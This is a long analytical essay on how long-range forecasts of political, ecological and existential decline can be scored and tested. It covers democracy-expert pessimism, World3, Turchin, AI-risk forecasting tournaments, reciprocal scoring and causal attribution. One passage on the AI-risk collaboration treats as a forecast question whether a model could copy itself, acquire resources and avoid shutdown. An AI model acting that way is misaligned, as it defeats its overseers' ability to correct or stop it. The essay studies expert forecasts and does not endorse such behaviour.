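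Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The samples were small, and the forecasters classified themselves as experts or not. They spent about a minute on each country. The probability scale went up in steps of ten points, so anyone who thought an event had a 3% chance had to choose between 0 and 10%, and 65% of all answers were zero. The period was also calm. They see the study as a reason to run better ones, which seems right. The study is good evidence that some people could foresee some slow changes 25 years ahead, but weak evidence about which other changes can be foreseen.

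### A crowd of pessimists

American political scientists have done worse over much shorter periods. Bright Line Watch had for years asked them how likely specific political events were, but had not systematically checked their accuracy. John Carey, one of its directors, got to know Andrew Little while they were arguing over whether democracy experts had become too gloomy. According to Dartmouth's *Bright Line Watch Stands Sentry on Democracy* (2025), the group then invited Little to analyse its forecasts.

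*The Accuracy of Expert Forecasts of Negative Democratic Events*, by Little and Bright Line Watch, examined 69 events that would clearly be bad for democracy, such as a disputed election leading to violence that killed more than ten people. Each event received about 254 forecasts on average. The experts gave these events an average probability of 45%, and 22% of them happened. The gap was widest for the October 2024 forecasts, which averaged 44%, while 11% of the events happened.

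Individual forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.20, and the median forecast for each event had an error of 0.17. Both are better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. But always answering 22%, the share of events that happened, would also have given an error of 0.17 (0.22 × 0.78), so even the median was no more accurate than a forecast based only on how often such events happen.

The experts could tell very likely events from unlikely ones, but their forecasts were least accurate for events with a median between 50% and 75%. Of the 40 events with a median below 50%, one happened, the indictment of President Biden's son by the end of 2023. Of the 16 with a median above 75%, 13 happened. If 22% of all the events happened, only about one of the remaining 13 events did.

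Specialists in American politics overestimated the danger by almost 20 percentage points, which was less than experts in other fields did. The forecasts of those who rated American democracy lowest were barely more accurate than guesses. Experts who had completed ten or more of the surveys were more accurate than newcomers.

Little calls the error pessimism, but the forecasters may instead tend to overrate any striking event. He had only nine forecasts of good or neutral events, too few to tell the two explanations apart.

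### Does the correction work on new events?

Little also fitted a curve that converts the experts' median into the frequency with which such events had happened. This correction reduced the error to 0.10, a large improvement, but he fitted and scored the curve on the same 69 events, and the report mentions no events held back for a test. A flexible curve fitted to 69 events will fit some patterns that are due to chance, so its error on new events is likely to be higher.

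Bright Line Watch used the correction again in *Accelerated transgressions in the second Trump presidency* (2025). The corrected forecasts were close to those of Metaculus, but both could have been wrong. Bright Line Watch applied the correction once more in July 2026, without reporting how accurate the corrected forecasts had been in the meantime.

A few of the questions from February 2025 can now be scored. The experts gave a 67% chance that the Justice Department would announce, before 2026, an investigation or prosecution of a Democrat who had been president, vice president, a congressional leader or an impeachment manager. They gave a 51% chance that Trump would invoke the Insurrection Act that year and a 40% chance that he would adjourn Congress. Metaculus forecasters gave 40%, 20% and 8%. None of these events happened. The mean squared error on the three questions was 0.29 for the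 experts and 0.07 for Metaculus, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Bright Line Watch had singled out these questions because the two groups disagreed so much, so they are not a fair sample, but they suggest that the experts were still too pessimistic.

The first proper test of the correction is a set of nine forecasts from November 2024 that were still unresolved when Little published the correction. The median forecasts come from Bright Line Watch's *America Looks Ahead to a Second Trump Term* (2024).

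| Event | Median forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department told to suspend a prosecution over the 2020 election or 6 January | 98% | Happened |
| Trump pardons himself | 79% | Open until January 2029 |
| Justice Department told to investigate Biden or another leading Democrat | 75% | Happened, on a fair reading |
| Board created to review generals and recommend removals | 70% | Open until January 2029 |
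| Millions of undocumented immigrants detained and deported | 67% | Open, and dependent on who counts |
| Federal Communications Commission used to challenge a broadcast licence | 65% | Disputed |
| Tens of thousands of civil servants fired | 63% | Happened |
| Senate parliamentarian removed by 30 June 2025 | 50% | Did not happen |
| Trump attempts to stay in power after January 2029 | 45% | Open until January 2029 |

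Some of these questions took judgement to resolve. In September 2025 Trump publicly urged his attorney general to act against several opponents, including Senator Adam Schiff and New York's attorney general, Letitia James, and the Justice Department later charged James. That seems enough for the 2024 question, which asks whether the administration directed an investigation of a "leading Democrat". But the stricter question, about an announced case against someone from a fixed list of offices, was still open in August 2026. On deportations, the government counted about 600,000 removals by the end of 2025 and some 1.9 million people who it said had left on their own, so the answer may depend on whether leaving under pressure counts as deportation. The Federal Communications Commission has investigated broadcasters and its chairman has threatened their licences, but people would disagree about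 whether that is a challenge.

Little's correction has probably made the experts' forecasts worse so far. On the four events that can be settled, the experts' raw medians have an error of 0.11. Little's curve lowers a forecast of 70% to 41% and one of 50% to 14%, but barely changes forecasts near 100%. Linear interpolation between those points gives corrected forecasts of about 51% for the investigation and 32% for the firings, and raises the error for the four events to about 0.18.

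But that comparison favours the pessimists, because an event can settle as a yes on any day, while most of these cannot settle as a no until Trump's term ends. If he does not pardon himself, create the board or try to stay in office, the error over seven events will be about 0.25 for the raw medians and 0.18 for the corrected ones. The firings show how the correction could still fail. Their median forecast was 63%, in a range where almost none of the earlier events had happened, and a curve estimated under earlier conditions could not account for a president who would do more of what he had promised.

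### The Limits to Growth

Other forecasters start from the forces they think drive a decline, rather than from a list of events. The best-known example is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows and colleagues. They built a computer model, World3, that links population, food, industrial output, pollution and natural resources, and ran it under different assumptions. In the "standard run", industry uses up the resources that are cheapest to extract, then has to spend more and more of its capital on extraction until it can no longer replace its own machinery. Industrial output falls, followed by food supply and population.

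Resilience dates the start of decline to the mid-2020s for industrial output and the mid-2030s for population. Meadows and colleagues said they were describing how the system tends to behave, not predicting exact dates. Readers have compared their curves with the data ever since.

The Australian researcher Graham Turner found that the data matched the standard run well. In *Update to limits to growth* (2021), Gaya Herrington compared the data with four scenarios and found that two scenarios other than the standard run fit best. One has twice the natural resources and ends in a collapse caused by pollution. The other assumes rapid technological progress and has a much milder decline. Growth stalls in both within a decade or two of 2020, but they differ on whether civilisation collapses.

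This can happen because the scenarios differ mainly in limits that the world had not yet reached. Suppose a country digs up 10 million tonnes of ore this year and 3% more each year after that. The ore will run out after about 47 years if the ground holds 1,000 million tonnes, and after about 66 years if it holds 2,000 million. Production is the same in both cases for the first 46 years, so a perfect fit over that time can't show which deposit the country has. In World3 the curves separate somewhat earlier, because extraction becomes more expensive as resources run down, but the problem is similar. A forecast of endless growth would also have fitted most of the data up to 2020.

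In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted World3's parameters to match the data better. The recalibrated model still overshoots and collapses, with higher peaks that come a few years later. According to *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, the new curve implies a significant slump in the world economy by 2025. The paper compares this with motor vehicle production, which did not slump. Vehicles are only one product, so this is weak evidence against the model, but it does come from the period in which the scenarios differ.

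Recalibrating a model once is reasonable. If researchers do it every few years and the peak moves back each time, the model will always fit past data and its forecast will never be proved wrong. To prevent this, its supporters could name a date now. If world industrial output in 2035 is clearly above its 2025 level, the standard run will have been wrong about timing by at least a decade. Population is another test, because United Nations demographers expect it to keep growing until the 2080s. Neither result would refute the scenario with twice the resources or the general claim that growth must end some day. That general claim has no deadline, and Ehrlich's lost bet on metals did not refute it either.

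### Turchin's turbulent 2020

In February 2010 Peter Turchin, an ecologist who had turned to studying history mathematically, wrote in a letter to *Nature* that the next decade was likely to bring growing instability in the United States and western Europe. In 2020 the United States had mass protests and riots, and in January 2021 a crowd stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying an election. Many people have since called the forecast a remarkable success.

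His mechanism comes from the sociologist Jack Goldstone's work on revolutions. When wages stagnate, more people have reason to protest. The gains go to the top, so the number of wealthy and highly educated people grows faster than the number of powerful positions, and some of the losers turn against the system. Meanwhile the state runs up debts and loses public trust. Turchin later combined these pressures into an index by multiplying them:

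political stress = mass discontent × competition among elites × weakness of the state

If each of the three factors rises by half, the index more than triples (1.5³ ≈ 3.4). Turchin also pointed to peaks of American violence around 1870, 1920 and 1970, and suggested that another might be due around 2020.

Turchin and Andrey Korotayev (2020) tested the forecast themselves in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*. They used an archive of political event counts by country and found that anti-government demonstrations and riots had increased dramatically in the United States, Britain and several other western European countries. The forecast deserves some credit because the previous decade had been fairly quiet in America, and anyone who extended that trend would have expected more quiet.

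It is hard to say how much credit Turchin's forecast deserves. He gave no probability and did not say how large a rise in unrest would confirm it, so a modest increase in demonstrations could also have counted as a success. The archive relies on newspaper reports, and a change in what newspapers cover can look like a change in unrest. Demonstrations also became more common across much of the world in the 2010s, in countries with very different wages, elites and public finances. Smartphones may explain part of that increase. If so, Turchin could have correctly forecast the unrest but misidentified its cause.

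The fifty-year rhythm is the weakest part. It depends on three peaks, and Turchin acknowledges that there was no comparable one around 1820. The index of stress has more support, but it describes pressure that builds over decades and does not give the probability of an outbreak in any given year. Turchin published the full formula only in 2013, after choosing its parts with American history in view. A better test would be to calculate the index for many countries with a fixed formula, state the implied probability of unrest for each, and then compare those probabilities with what happens.

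### Predicting the year a state fails

The Political Instability Task Force, a group of researchers funded by the American government, has done something closer to that. It began in 1994 as the State Failure Task Force and tries to predict when countries will suffer a civil war, a genocide or the sudden breakdown of a democracy or other regime. Each type of crisis has a written definition and a starting date, so anyone can check the forecasts.

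*A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (Goldstone, Bates and colleagues, 2010) uses four variables, chosen from hundreds that the task force tried: a country's type of government, its infant mortality, the number of neighbouring states in armed conflict, and whether the state discriminates against a minority. Type of government mattered most. The countries in greatest danger were partial democracies where politics had split into hostile factions. With data from two years earlier, the model correctly classified more than 80% of the countries that had a crisis and more than 80% of those that did not.

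This sounds better than it is, because Goldstone and colleagues compared each crisis with a few stable countries from the same year, which made crises much more common in their sample than in the real world. Suppose that three of 160 countries will enter a crisis in a given year, and that the model correctly classifies 80% of both the crisis countries and the stable ones. On average, it will flag 2.4 of the three crisis countries and about 31 stable ones, so only about 7% of its alarms will be right. In 2001, Gary King and Langche Zeng made a related criticism of the task force's early work, showing that its probabilities were misleading without a correction for how rare state failure is.

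The alarms are still useful, because in this example a flagged country has a 7% chance of a crisis in a year, about fifteen times the chance for an unflagged one. If its risk stays the same, it has a 52% chance of at least one crisis over ten years. Most of the false alarms in any one year come from countries that really are fragile, even though they had no crisis that year.

The model achieves this by leaving out much of what people mean by slow decline. Hungary's democracy weakened through many legal changes over sixteen years, and a definition based on sudden breakdown may never give such a case a starting date. Turchin's theory covers the gradual build-up but gives no testable probability for any year. The task force can test its probabilities every year, but only for decline that ends in a crisis.

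### Distance matters less than the kind of question

Within each of Tetlock's topics, accuracy fell as forecasts covered longer periods, but it varied more between topics. Over 25 years, nuclear specialists had half the error of the base rate, while border specialists had only an eighth less error than the base rate. The individual experts whom Little studied did worse than the base rate, although most of their questions concerned the next few months or years. The nuclear specialists had an advantage because the outcomes they forecast had a few well-understood causes and Tetlock had picked questions to suit forecasters.

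Experts are not always too gloomy. Tetlock's forecasters overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons over 25 years by about six percentage points, but underestimated border changes by about three. Little notes that specialists in existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) have been much more pessimistic than superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Yet the two groups performed about equally well on 38 shorter-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. So it would be a mistake to apply Little's correction for American political scientists to every worried expert.

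These records are unusual because they could be scored at all. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for old forecasts of ten years or more to measure their accuracy, and concluded that he could learn little from them. Most forecasters had given no probabilities. Hardly anyone had recorded what a simple rule or an ordinary educated person would have predicted, so he couldn't tell good forecasts from easy ones. Even precise forecasts could be hard to check. For example, researchers trying to score a 1980 prediction that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000 found two sources, but neither had a figure for that year.

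Many other forecasts were too vague to be judged right or wrong. One from 1964 held that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Weather forecasts improved in those years, but nobody had said how often they had to be right to count as reliable. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 can be checked, and it was about ten parts per million too high.

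## Can a forecast be judged before the outcome is known?

Tetlock's forecasters waited 25 years for their last scores, and most people who now make forecasts for 2100 will not live to see theirs. In the meantime, others can check whether a person's forecasts are consistent with each other, or ask about events before the forecast date that should change those forecasts. People who disagree can look for such events together. Researchers have also tried scoring forecasters on how well they predict each other's answers.

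### When a forecast should fall

If an event has the same chance *f* of happening every year, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* years is

1 − (1 − *f*)ᵀ

A risk of 1% a year gives a 63.4% chance of at least one event in a century. The chance is below 100% because some centuries would contain more than one event and others none.

The formula can also convert a long-range forecast into a yearly risk. Suppose that in 2025 someone gives a 20% chance that a country's army will seize power by 2100, which implies a risk of about 0.3% a year. If the army doesn't seize power and the forecaster's estimate of the yearly risk stays the same, the forecast for 2100 has to fall, because fewer years remain.

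| Year of forecast | Forecast for 2100 if the yearly risk stays at 0.3% | Yearly risk implied by still saying 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20% | 0.30% |
| 2050 | 14% | 0.45% |
| 2075 | 7% | 0.89% |
| 2090 | 3% | 2.2% |

A forecaster who keeps giving a 20% chance of an event by a fixed date has become much more worried, because the same probability now covers less time. A reader can separate a change of view from the effect of passing time by converting each forecast into a yearly risk and comparing the results. Bright Line Watch uses the same idea to correct for the approaching end of 2026.

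The estimated yearly risk may also justifiably fall a little, because quiet years are evidence of a lower risk. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance each to a yearly risk of 3% and one of 0.1%. After twenty years without a coup, their belief in the higher figure should drop to 36%, and their forecast for the following ten years from 13.6% to 10%.

A constant yearly risk suits coups, which happen on a particular date and can come in almost any year, but it fits accumulating damage badly. In the earlier example of a house on a hillside, the yearly risk of a slide rose from 1% to 10% over a decade, for a total risk of 43%. If the house is still standing after five years, the risk over the next five is 34%, compared with 25% if the same total came from a constant yearly risk. An engineer who made the original forecast and now says 34% has not changed their mind, but anyone using the constant-risk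 formula would think the engineer had become more worried.

When erosion is steady, the absence of a catastrophe so far may be no evidence about whether one is coming. Suppose a field has 20 centimetres of topsoil and loses it at a constant rate, with all rates from 0.8 to 1.2 millimetres a year equally likely. The chance that less than 10 centimetres will remain after 90 years is about 22%, because that requires a rate above 1.11 millimetres a year. If the field has lost 52 millimetres after 45 years, the forecast probability should rise to nearly 100%, and if it has lost 45, the probability should fall to nearly zero. In both cases, more than 10 centimetres still remain. Forecasters of steady losses should therefore state which measurements they expect along the way, because these can test the forecast long before the deadline.

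Checks like these can expose a contradiction, but they can't show that a forecast is right. One person can put the risk of a coup at 1% a year and another at 0.001%, and both can be consistent for decades.

### Questions that would change a forecaster's mind

An earlier event can help test a distant forecast if the forecaster says beforehand how much it would change their view. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for such events for one question, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction.

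A conditional tree is a diagram of possible events in which each yes or no leads to a new probability for the final outcome. To find events for such trees, researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Each named events, usually one for each of three dates, that they considered at least 10% likely and that would greatly raise their estimate of the risk if they happened. The researchers used the interviews to write 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.

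The survey asked people to revise answers that contradicted each other. For example, someone who gives an event a 20% chance, and extinction a 10% chance if the event happens, cannot put the overall risk of extinction below 2%.

The value of information is how much learning the answer to one question is expected to change a forecast of another. Let *p* be the current probability of the final outcome, *c* the probability of the earlier event, and *q*₁ and *q*₀ the probabilities of the final outcome if the earlier event does and does not happen. Then

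value of information = *c* × D(*q*₁, *p*) + (1 − *c*) × D(*q*₀, *p*)

where D(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

D measures how far the forecast moves, and is zero if it does not change. A question has the maximum value, −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), if its answer reveals the final outcome. McCaslin and colleagues report each question's value as a percentage of that maximum.

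The highest-scoring question for 2030 was about AI systems shutting large numbers of people out of such things as voting or their own bank accounts. One forecaster gave this a 0.5% chance and said it would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. For the figures to be consistent, the risk if it doesn't happen must be about 0.05%. D is then about 0.367 for a yes and 0.00015 for a no, so

value of information ≈ (0.005 × 0.367) + (0.995 × 0.00015) ≈ 0.0020

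The maximum for a 0.1% risk is about 0.0079, so the question is worth 25% of it. This share is high for such an unlikely event because half of this forecaster's total risk lies in the futures where the event happens.

The question scored an average of only 3.55% of the maximum across all eight forecasters, and most of that came from one person. The other seven must have averaged about 0.5%. McCaslin and colleagues kept the extreme answer in the average because they reasoned that, in so small a group, it may represent a real faction. That is a fair reason to report it, but one person is weak evidence that such a faction exists.

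The main result is that, among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the AI questions that had attracted the most users on two forecasting websites (*p* = .025). The ratio would have been around six if the top question had scored 0.5%. Some of the advantage comes from selection, because the researchers had cut the 75 questions to a shortlist partly by using quick forecasts from the same eight people who later rated the questions. The websites were also not designed to find questions that would change anyone's mind about extinction.

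The study is reasonable evidence that asking experts what would change their minds produces more useful questions than picking popular ones, but it is too small to show which question is best. The eight forecasters' ratings did not differ significantly between any two shortlisted questions after a correction for the number of comparisons. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction also rose, from 0.25% in July 2023 to 0.94% in early 2024, when only seven of them answered. Most of the rise came from one person, who went from 1% to 4.2%.

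A separate group of 11 experts, who were much more worried about AI, found later questions more informative. For them, questions resolving by 2030 averaged 0.63% of the maximum, and those resolving between 2040 and 2070 averaged 5.9%. Only four to six of them answered each question, but the pattern is plausible because a sign seen in 2065 can be better evidence about 2100 than one seen in 2030, though it leaves less time to act.

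Several events together can be more informative than any one of them. The superforecasters considered four warning signs, two for 2030 and two for 2050. They would multiply their estimate of the risk by about 11 if all four appeared and cut it by about 70% if none did. These are only predictions of how they will react. If a warning sign appears and a forecaster finds reasons to leave their estimate unchanged, the stated value of information will have been wrong. McCaslin and colleagues want to check this when the questions begin to resolve in 2030.

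### Twenty per cent against 0.12%

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by the Forecasting Research Institute, describes an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. The organisers looked for events that would bring two opposing groups closer together. For eight weeks in 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics read, argued and made forecasts. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, and the worried group were experts recommended by the project's funder and by people in the effective altruism movement. The organisers picked both groups because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't show how divided experts are in general.

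During the project, the worried group's median forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the arguments they had heard. Lack of effort is a poor explanation for the remaining disagreement, since the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31, and each group could summarise the other's case well.

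One of the best near-term questions was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to close about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap between a typical pair of opponents, or roughly 5%. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, one of the researchers, said that the sceptics gave such a finding about a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1% if it happened.

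A tenfold rise in the sceptic's estimate, from 0.1% to 1%, hardly narrows the gap between the two sides. Suppose a worried participant puts the risk at 20% and gives the finding a 50% chance of appearing. They would raise their estimate to 30% if it appeared and lower it to 10% if it didn't. If it appeared, the two sides would be 29 points apart, further than before, although the worried estimate would be only 30 times the sceptical one instead of 200 times. If it didn't, they would be within about 10 points of each other, almost entirely because the worried participant had moved. The question is useful mainly because it commits both sides in advance to how they would revise their estimates.

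It can be unclear whether an event should make forecasters more or less worried. In the conditional trees study, worried experts said that a warning event in which AI systems shut people out of public life would make extinction more likely. In the adversarial collaboration, a similar group said that AI disasters with many deaths would make them less worried, mostly because governments would respond. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute suggest that the difference may come from the kind of event or from which handful of people happened to answer. Either way, forecasters need to say beforehand whether an event would raise or lower their estimate of the risk. Otherwise both sides could claim the same disaster as support, worried people because it shows the danger and sceptics because it will make people careful.

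Most of the collaboration's questions resolve only in 2030, so its near-term forecasts cannot yet show which group understood AI better. Some questions from an earlier, larger tournament have resolved, and neither the experts nor the superforecasters did well at predicting the speed of AI progress. According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the superforecasters gave a 9.7% chance to advances on AI benchmarks that later happened. This is a reason to distrust their sense of timing, but a weaker reason to doubt their estimates of extinction, because someone can expect rapid progress and still think that people will handle it safely.

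The two groups disagreed less about the more distant future. For the next thousand years, the worried group gave a 40% chance to a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI, including a collapse in population or well-being, and the sceptics gave 30%. The worried group's median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. A single forecast for 2100 doesn't show this difference in timing, but forecasts for a series of dates would make it testable. If someone gives a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100, with 15 of those percentage points before 2060, their forecast for the rest of the century should fall to about 6% if 2060 arrives without a catastrophe. If they had instead spread the risk evenly over the years since 2023, it would fall only to about 11%.

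Waiting until 2100 would not settle the argument either, unless the catastrophe happened. The worried group gives an 80% chance that it won't happen by then, and the sceptics give 99.88%. If no catastrophe had happened by 2100, the odds would therefore shift towards the sceptics by a factor of only 1.25. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right would still give the worried group a 44% chance of being right.

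The failure to persuade was not unusual. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that four months of discussion in the earlier tournament, with rewards for sharing the best arguments, also left both sides roughly where they had started. Scholars who have collaborated with their academic opponents report more change in their views. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% described some change in belief, 24% described none, and 41% said it was complicated. But scholars can often design a study together and look at the result, while the participants in the AI project had mainly arguments.

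### Predicting other forecasters

Both groups in the AI project said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers changed their minds. Reciprocal scoring goes further by measuring accuracy against other people's forecasts. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose dividing forecasters with strong records into two teams that cannot communicate. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. Because the scores don't depend on the outcome, they can be ready within days, even for questions about 2100.

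The hope is that people will do best by giving their honest estimate. If a forecaster expects the other team to be careful and unbiased, their own view of the truth is the best guide to that team's answer. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the most accurate answer as the natural meeting point for people who all expect each other to aim for accuracy.

Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other's estimates can agree without working to find an accurate answer. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work. Once they have settled on any of these, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, their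 best chance of matching her is to do it too. This argument assumes that people who work hard will arrive at the same answer, which is least likely on the questions where this method is most needed.

People could also cheat by agreeing on answers with a friend on the other team, so Karger and colleagues recommend keeping membership anonymous. They recommend large teams because people might leave out something they know if they doubt that the other team knows it. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But people who read the same newspapers and speak the same languages will tend to miss the same articles, which makes the real chance higher.

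To test the method, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people in early June 2021 to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as oil prices, temperatures and Covid cases. They told one group, chosen at random, that the most accurate forecasters would win $100. A second group could win the same prize for coming closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't matter.

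On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate (*p* = .40), and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which covered people's full range of uncertainty, those who predicted the panel's answers did somewhat worse than those scored on the outcomes (*p* = .03). So the method loses little accuracy on questions that resolve within a month. Superforecasters' answers to such questions are worth predicting because of their record, but nobody has a comparable record on what the world will be like in 2100.

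A second study shows that forecasters can agree on how policies rank and still underestimate deaths. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen top forecasters predicted how many Americans would die of Covid with and without 13 policies, such as a mask mandate. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast was 280,000 deaths in 2020 and about 110,000 in 2021. The United States reported almost 379,000 in 2020 and almost 317,000 in the first nine months of 2021.

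There is no reason to think that reciprocal scoring caused the error, since other projections at the time were similar. But the teams' agreement did not reveal the error. The method can also penalise a forecaster who sees a mistake that others have missed. Suppose the true chance of a collapse is 10%, but nearly everyone says 2% because they have read the same studies. A forecaster who finds a flaw in the studies and expects the other team to have missed it will score better by saying 2% than by saying 10%. Of the 19 participants who completed a survey after the Covid study, seven admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though on average the difference was small.

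This weakness is especially serious for slow decline, because people's ideas of what is normal can all shift in the same way. Two teams of young fisheries scientists could agree closely on the future of a fish stock while both mistook its depleted state for its natural one.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept part of this criticism. They call scores of this kind a "silver standard" and recommend treating them warily. They propose that forecasters answer every long-range question twice, once with their own estimate and once with a prediction of what the other team will say. This would at least let dissenters record their real view, and it would show where people think their colleagues are wrong. However, only the prediction about the other team could be scored straight away.

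The organisers still have to choose the panel. On AI catastrophe, a panel of the sceptics would reward answers near 0.12%, and one of the worried experts would reward answers near 20%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock would choose people for their accuracy on questions that have already resolved, which makes sense when track records differ. But in the earlier tournament, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate on such questions, so their records give little reason to prefer either panel.

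## After a decline, can its cause be established?

A forecast that names a cause can come true from a different cause, as Turchin's forecast of unrest around 2020 may have done. To judge whether a forecast named the right cause, someone has to work out the actual cause afterwards, already knowing the outcome.

### Knowing the ending

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper, measured how knowing an event's outcome affects judgement. Students in Israel read a description of about 150 words of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the event had ended, and each of these groups was given a different ending.

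In all 24 comparisons, people who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher probability than people who had read no ending, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The endings also changed which facts seemed important. Students who believed that the British had won thought it highly relevant that British officers had learned caution from early defeats, while those who believed that the Gurkhas had won thought this much less relevant.

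Some of that increase could be sensible. Someone who knows of four similar wars, two of them Gurkha victories, might reasonably raise their estimate of a Gurkha victory from 50% to 60% on hearing of a third. Fischhoff therefore told another group the reported outcomes and asked them to answer as if they didn't know them. Their estimates for those outcomes were still 9.2 points higher than those of people who hadn't been told. In a related study, people forecast the results of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened.

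The size of this hindsight bias is less certain than 24 results out of 24 suggest. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of repeated experiments, lists three attempts to replicate the 1975 study. One with 890 participants found a clear effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and the register records the other two as failures. Forecasters can protect themselves with little effort by writing down their reasons as well as their probabilities, because they may otherwise remember them as poorly as Americans remembered how democratic their country used to be.

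Knowing the ending can also affect which moment people call the turning point. Garoupa, Rosales and Spruk (2025), in *Assaults on Judicial Independence under the Pretense of Modernization*, list the dates that scholars have proposed for the end of judicial independence in Venezuela. Scholars writing between 2001 and 2010 stressed a 2000 law that concentrated power in the executive. A 2020 study stressed a 2004 law that packed the Supreme Court with loyalists, and the years 2015 to 2017, when the court gave up any pretence of independence. Garoupa and colleagues favour 1999, when an emergency commission gained the power to evaluate judges. The earlier scholars could not have chosen 2015, so part of the disagreement comes from when each of them wrote.

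### Letting the data choose the date

A statistician can instead pick the date by a rule. The simplest rule for finding a change point is to try every possible date in a series of measurements. For each date, the statistician averages the measurements before it and those after it, then adds up the squared distance of each measurement from the average for its side. The date with the smallest total is the change point. The calculation uses only the measurements, so the statistician's knowledge of famous events, such as laws or coups, can't influence it.

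But the rule gives a date even when there was no break. Suppose an index falls steadily by one point a year, from 10 to 1. The squared distances from its overall average add up to 82.5. Splitting the series after the fifth year and measuring each part from its own average reduces the total to 20, the lowest of any split. The break therefore seems to explain about three quarters of the variation, although nothing special happened that year. If the same decline continues for five more years, the estimated break moves two or three years later.

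A careful analyst will therefore check whether a steady trend fits just as well, and in this example it fits perfectly. Testing more dates also makes it more likely that one will look like a break by chance. If each of 20 dates had an independent 5% chance of doing so, at least one would look like a break 64% of the time. Neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%.

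Even a genuine change point marks only the date when a measurement began to behave differently. When a cod stock is overfished, the break in the port records comes long after the damage. The date does not identify the cause, because several things usually happen in the same year, and it does not mean that the decline had become irreversible. It also would not have helped anyone at the time, because calculating it requires data from later years.

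### Seventy-five per cent and three per cent

Climate scientists can go further, because they have models in which they can remove a suspected cause and run the climate again. To study a heatwave, they simulate the climate many times with human greenhouse gases and many times without, and count how often a heatwave that severe occurs. If its yearly probability is *p*₁ with warming and *p*₀ without, then

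attributable fraction = 1 − *p*₀/*p*₁

With *p*₀ = 1% and *p*₁ = 4%, the fraction is 0.75.

Hannart, Pearl and colleagues (2015), in *Causal counterfactual theory for the attribution of weather and climate-related events*, connected this fraction to a general theory of causation. A cause is necessary if the event would not have happened without it. It is sufficient if it is enough to bring the event about where there would otherwise have been none. Under two assumptions, the attributable fraction is the probability that warming was necessary for the heatwave, and

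probability that warming was sufficient = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀) = 1 − 0.96/0.99 ≈ 0.03

Both figures come from one count. In the same 10,000 years, there would be 100 such heatwaves without warming and 400 with it. If the original 100 still happen with warming, the other 300 happen only because of it, and they make up 75% of the 400. But 9,900 of those years would have no heatwave without warming, and warming would cause a heatwave in only 300 of them, or about 3%.

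The 75% figure assumes that nothing else both drives the warming and changes the chance of a heatwave, and that warming never prevents a heatwave. If warming prevented 50 of the original 100 heatwaves, then 350 of the 400 would have needed warming, so without the second assumption 75% is a minimum.

So it can be true both that this heatwave probably wouldn't have happened without warming and that warming hardly ever produces such a heatwave in a given year. The probability that warming was both necessary and sufficient is *p*₁ − *p*₀, which is also 0.03 here. *Climate extreme event attribution using multivariate peaks-over-thresholds modeling and counterfactual theory* (2019) warns that a low value does not rule out a causal link.

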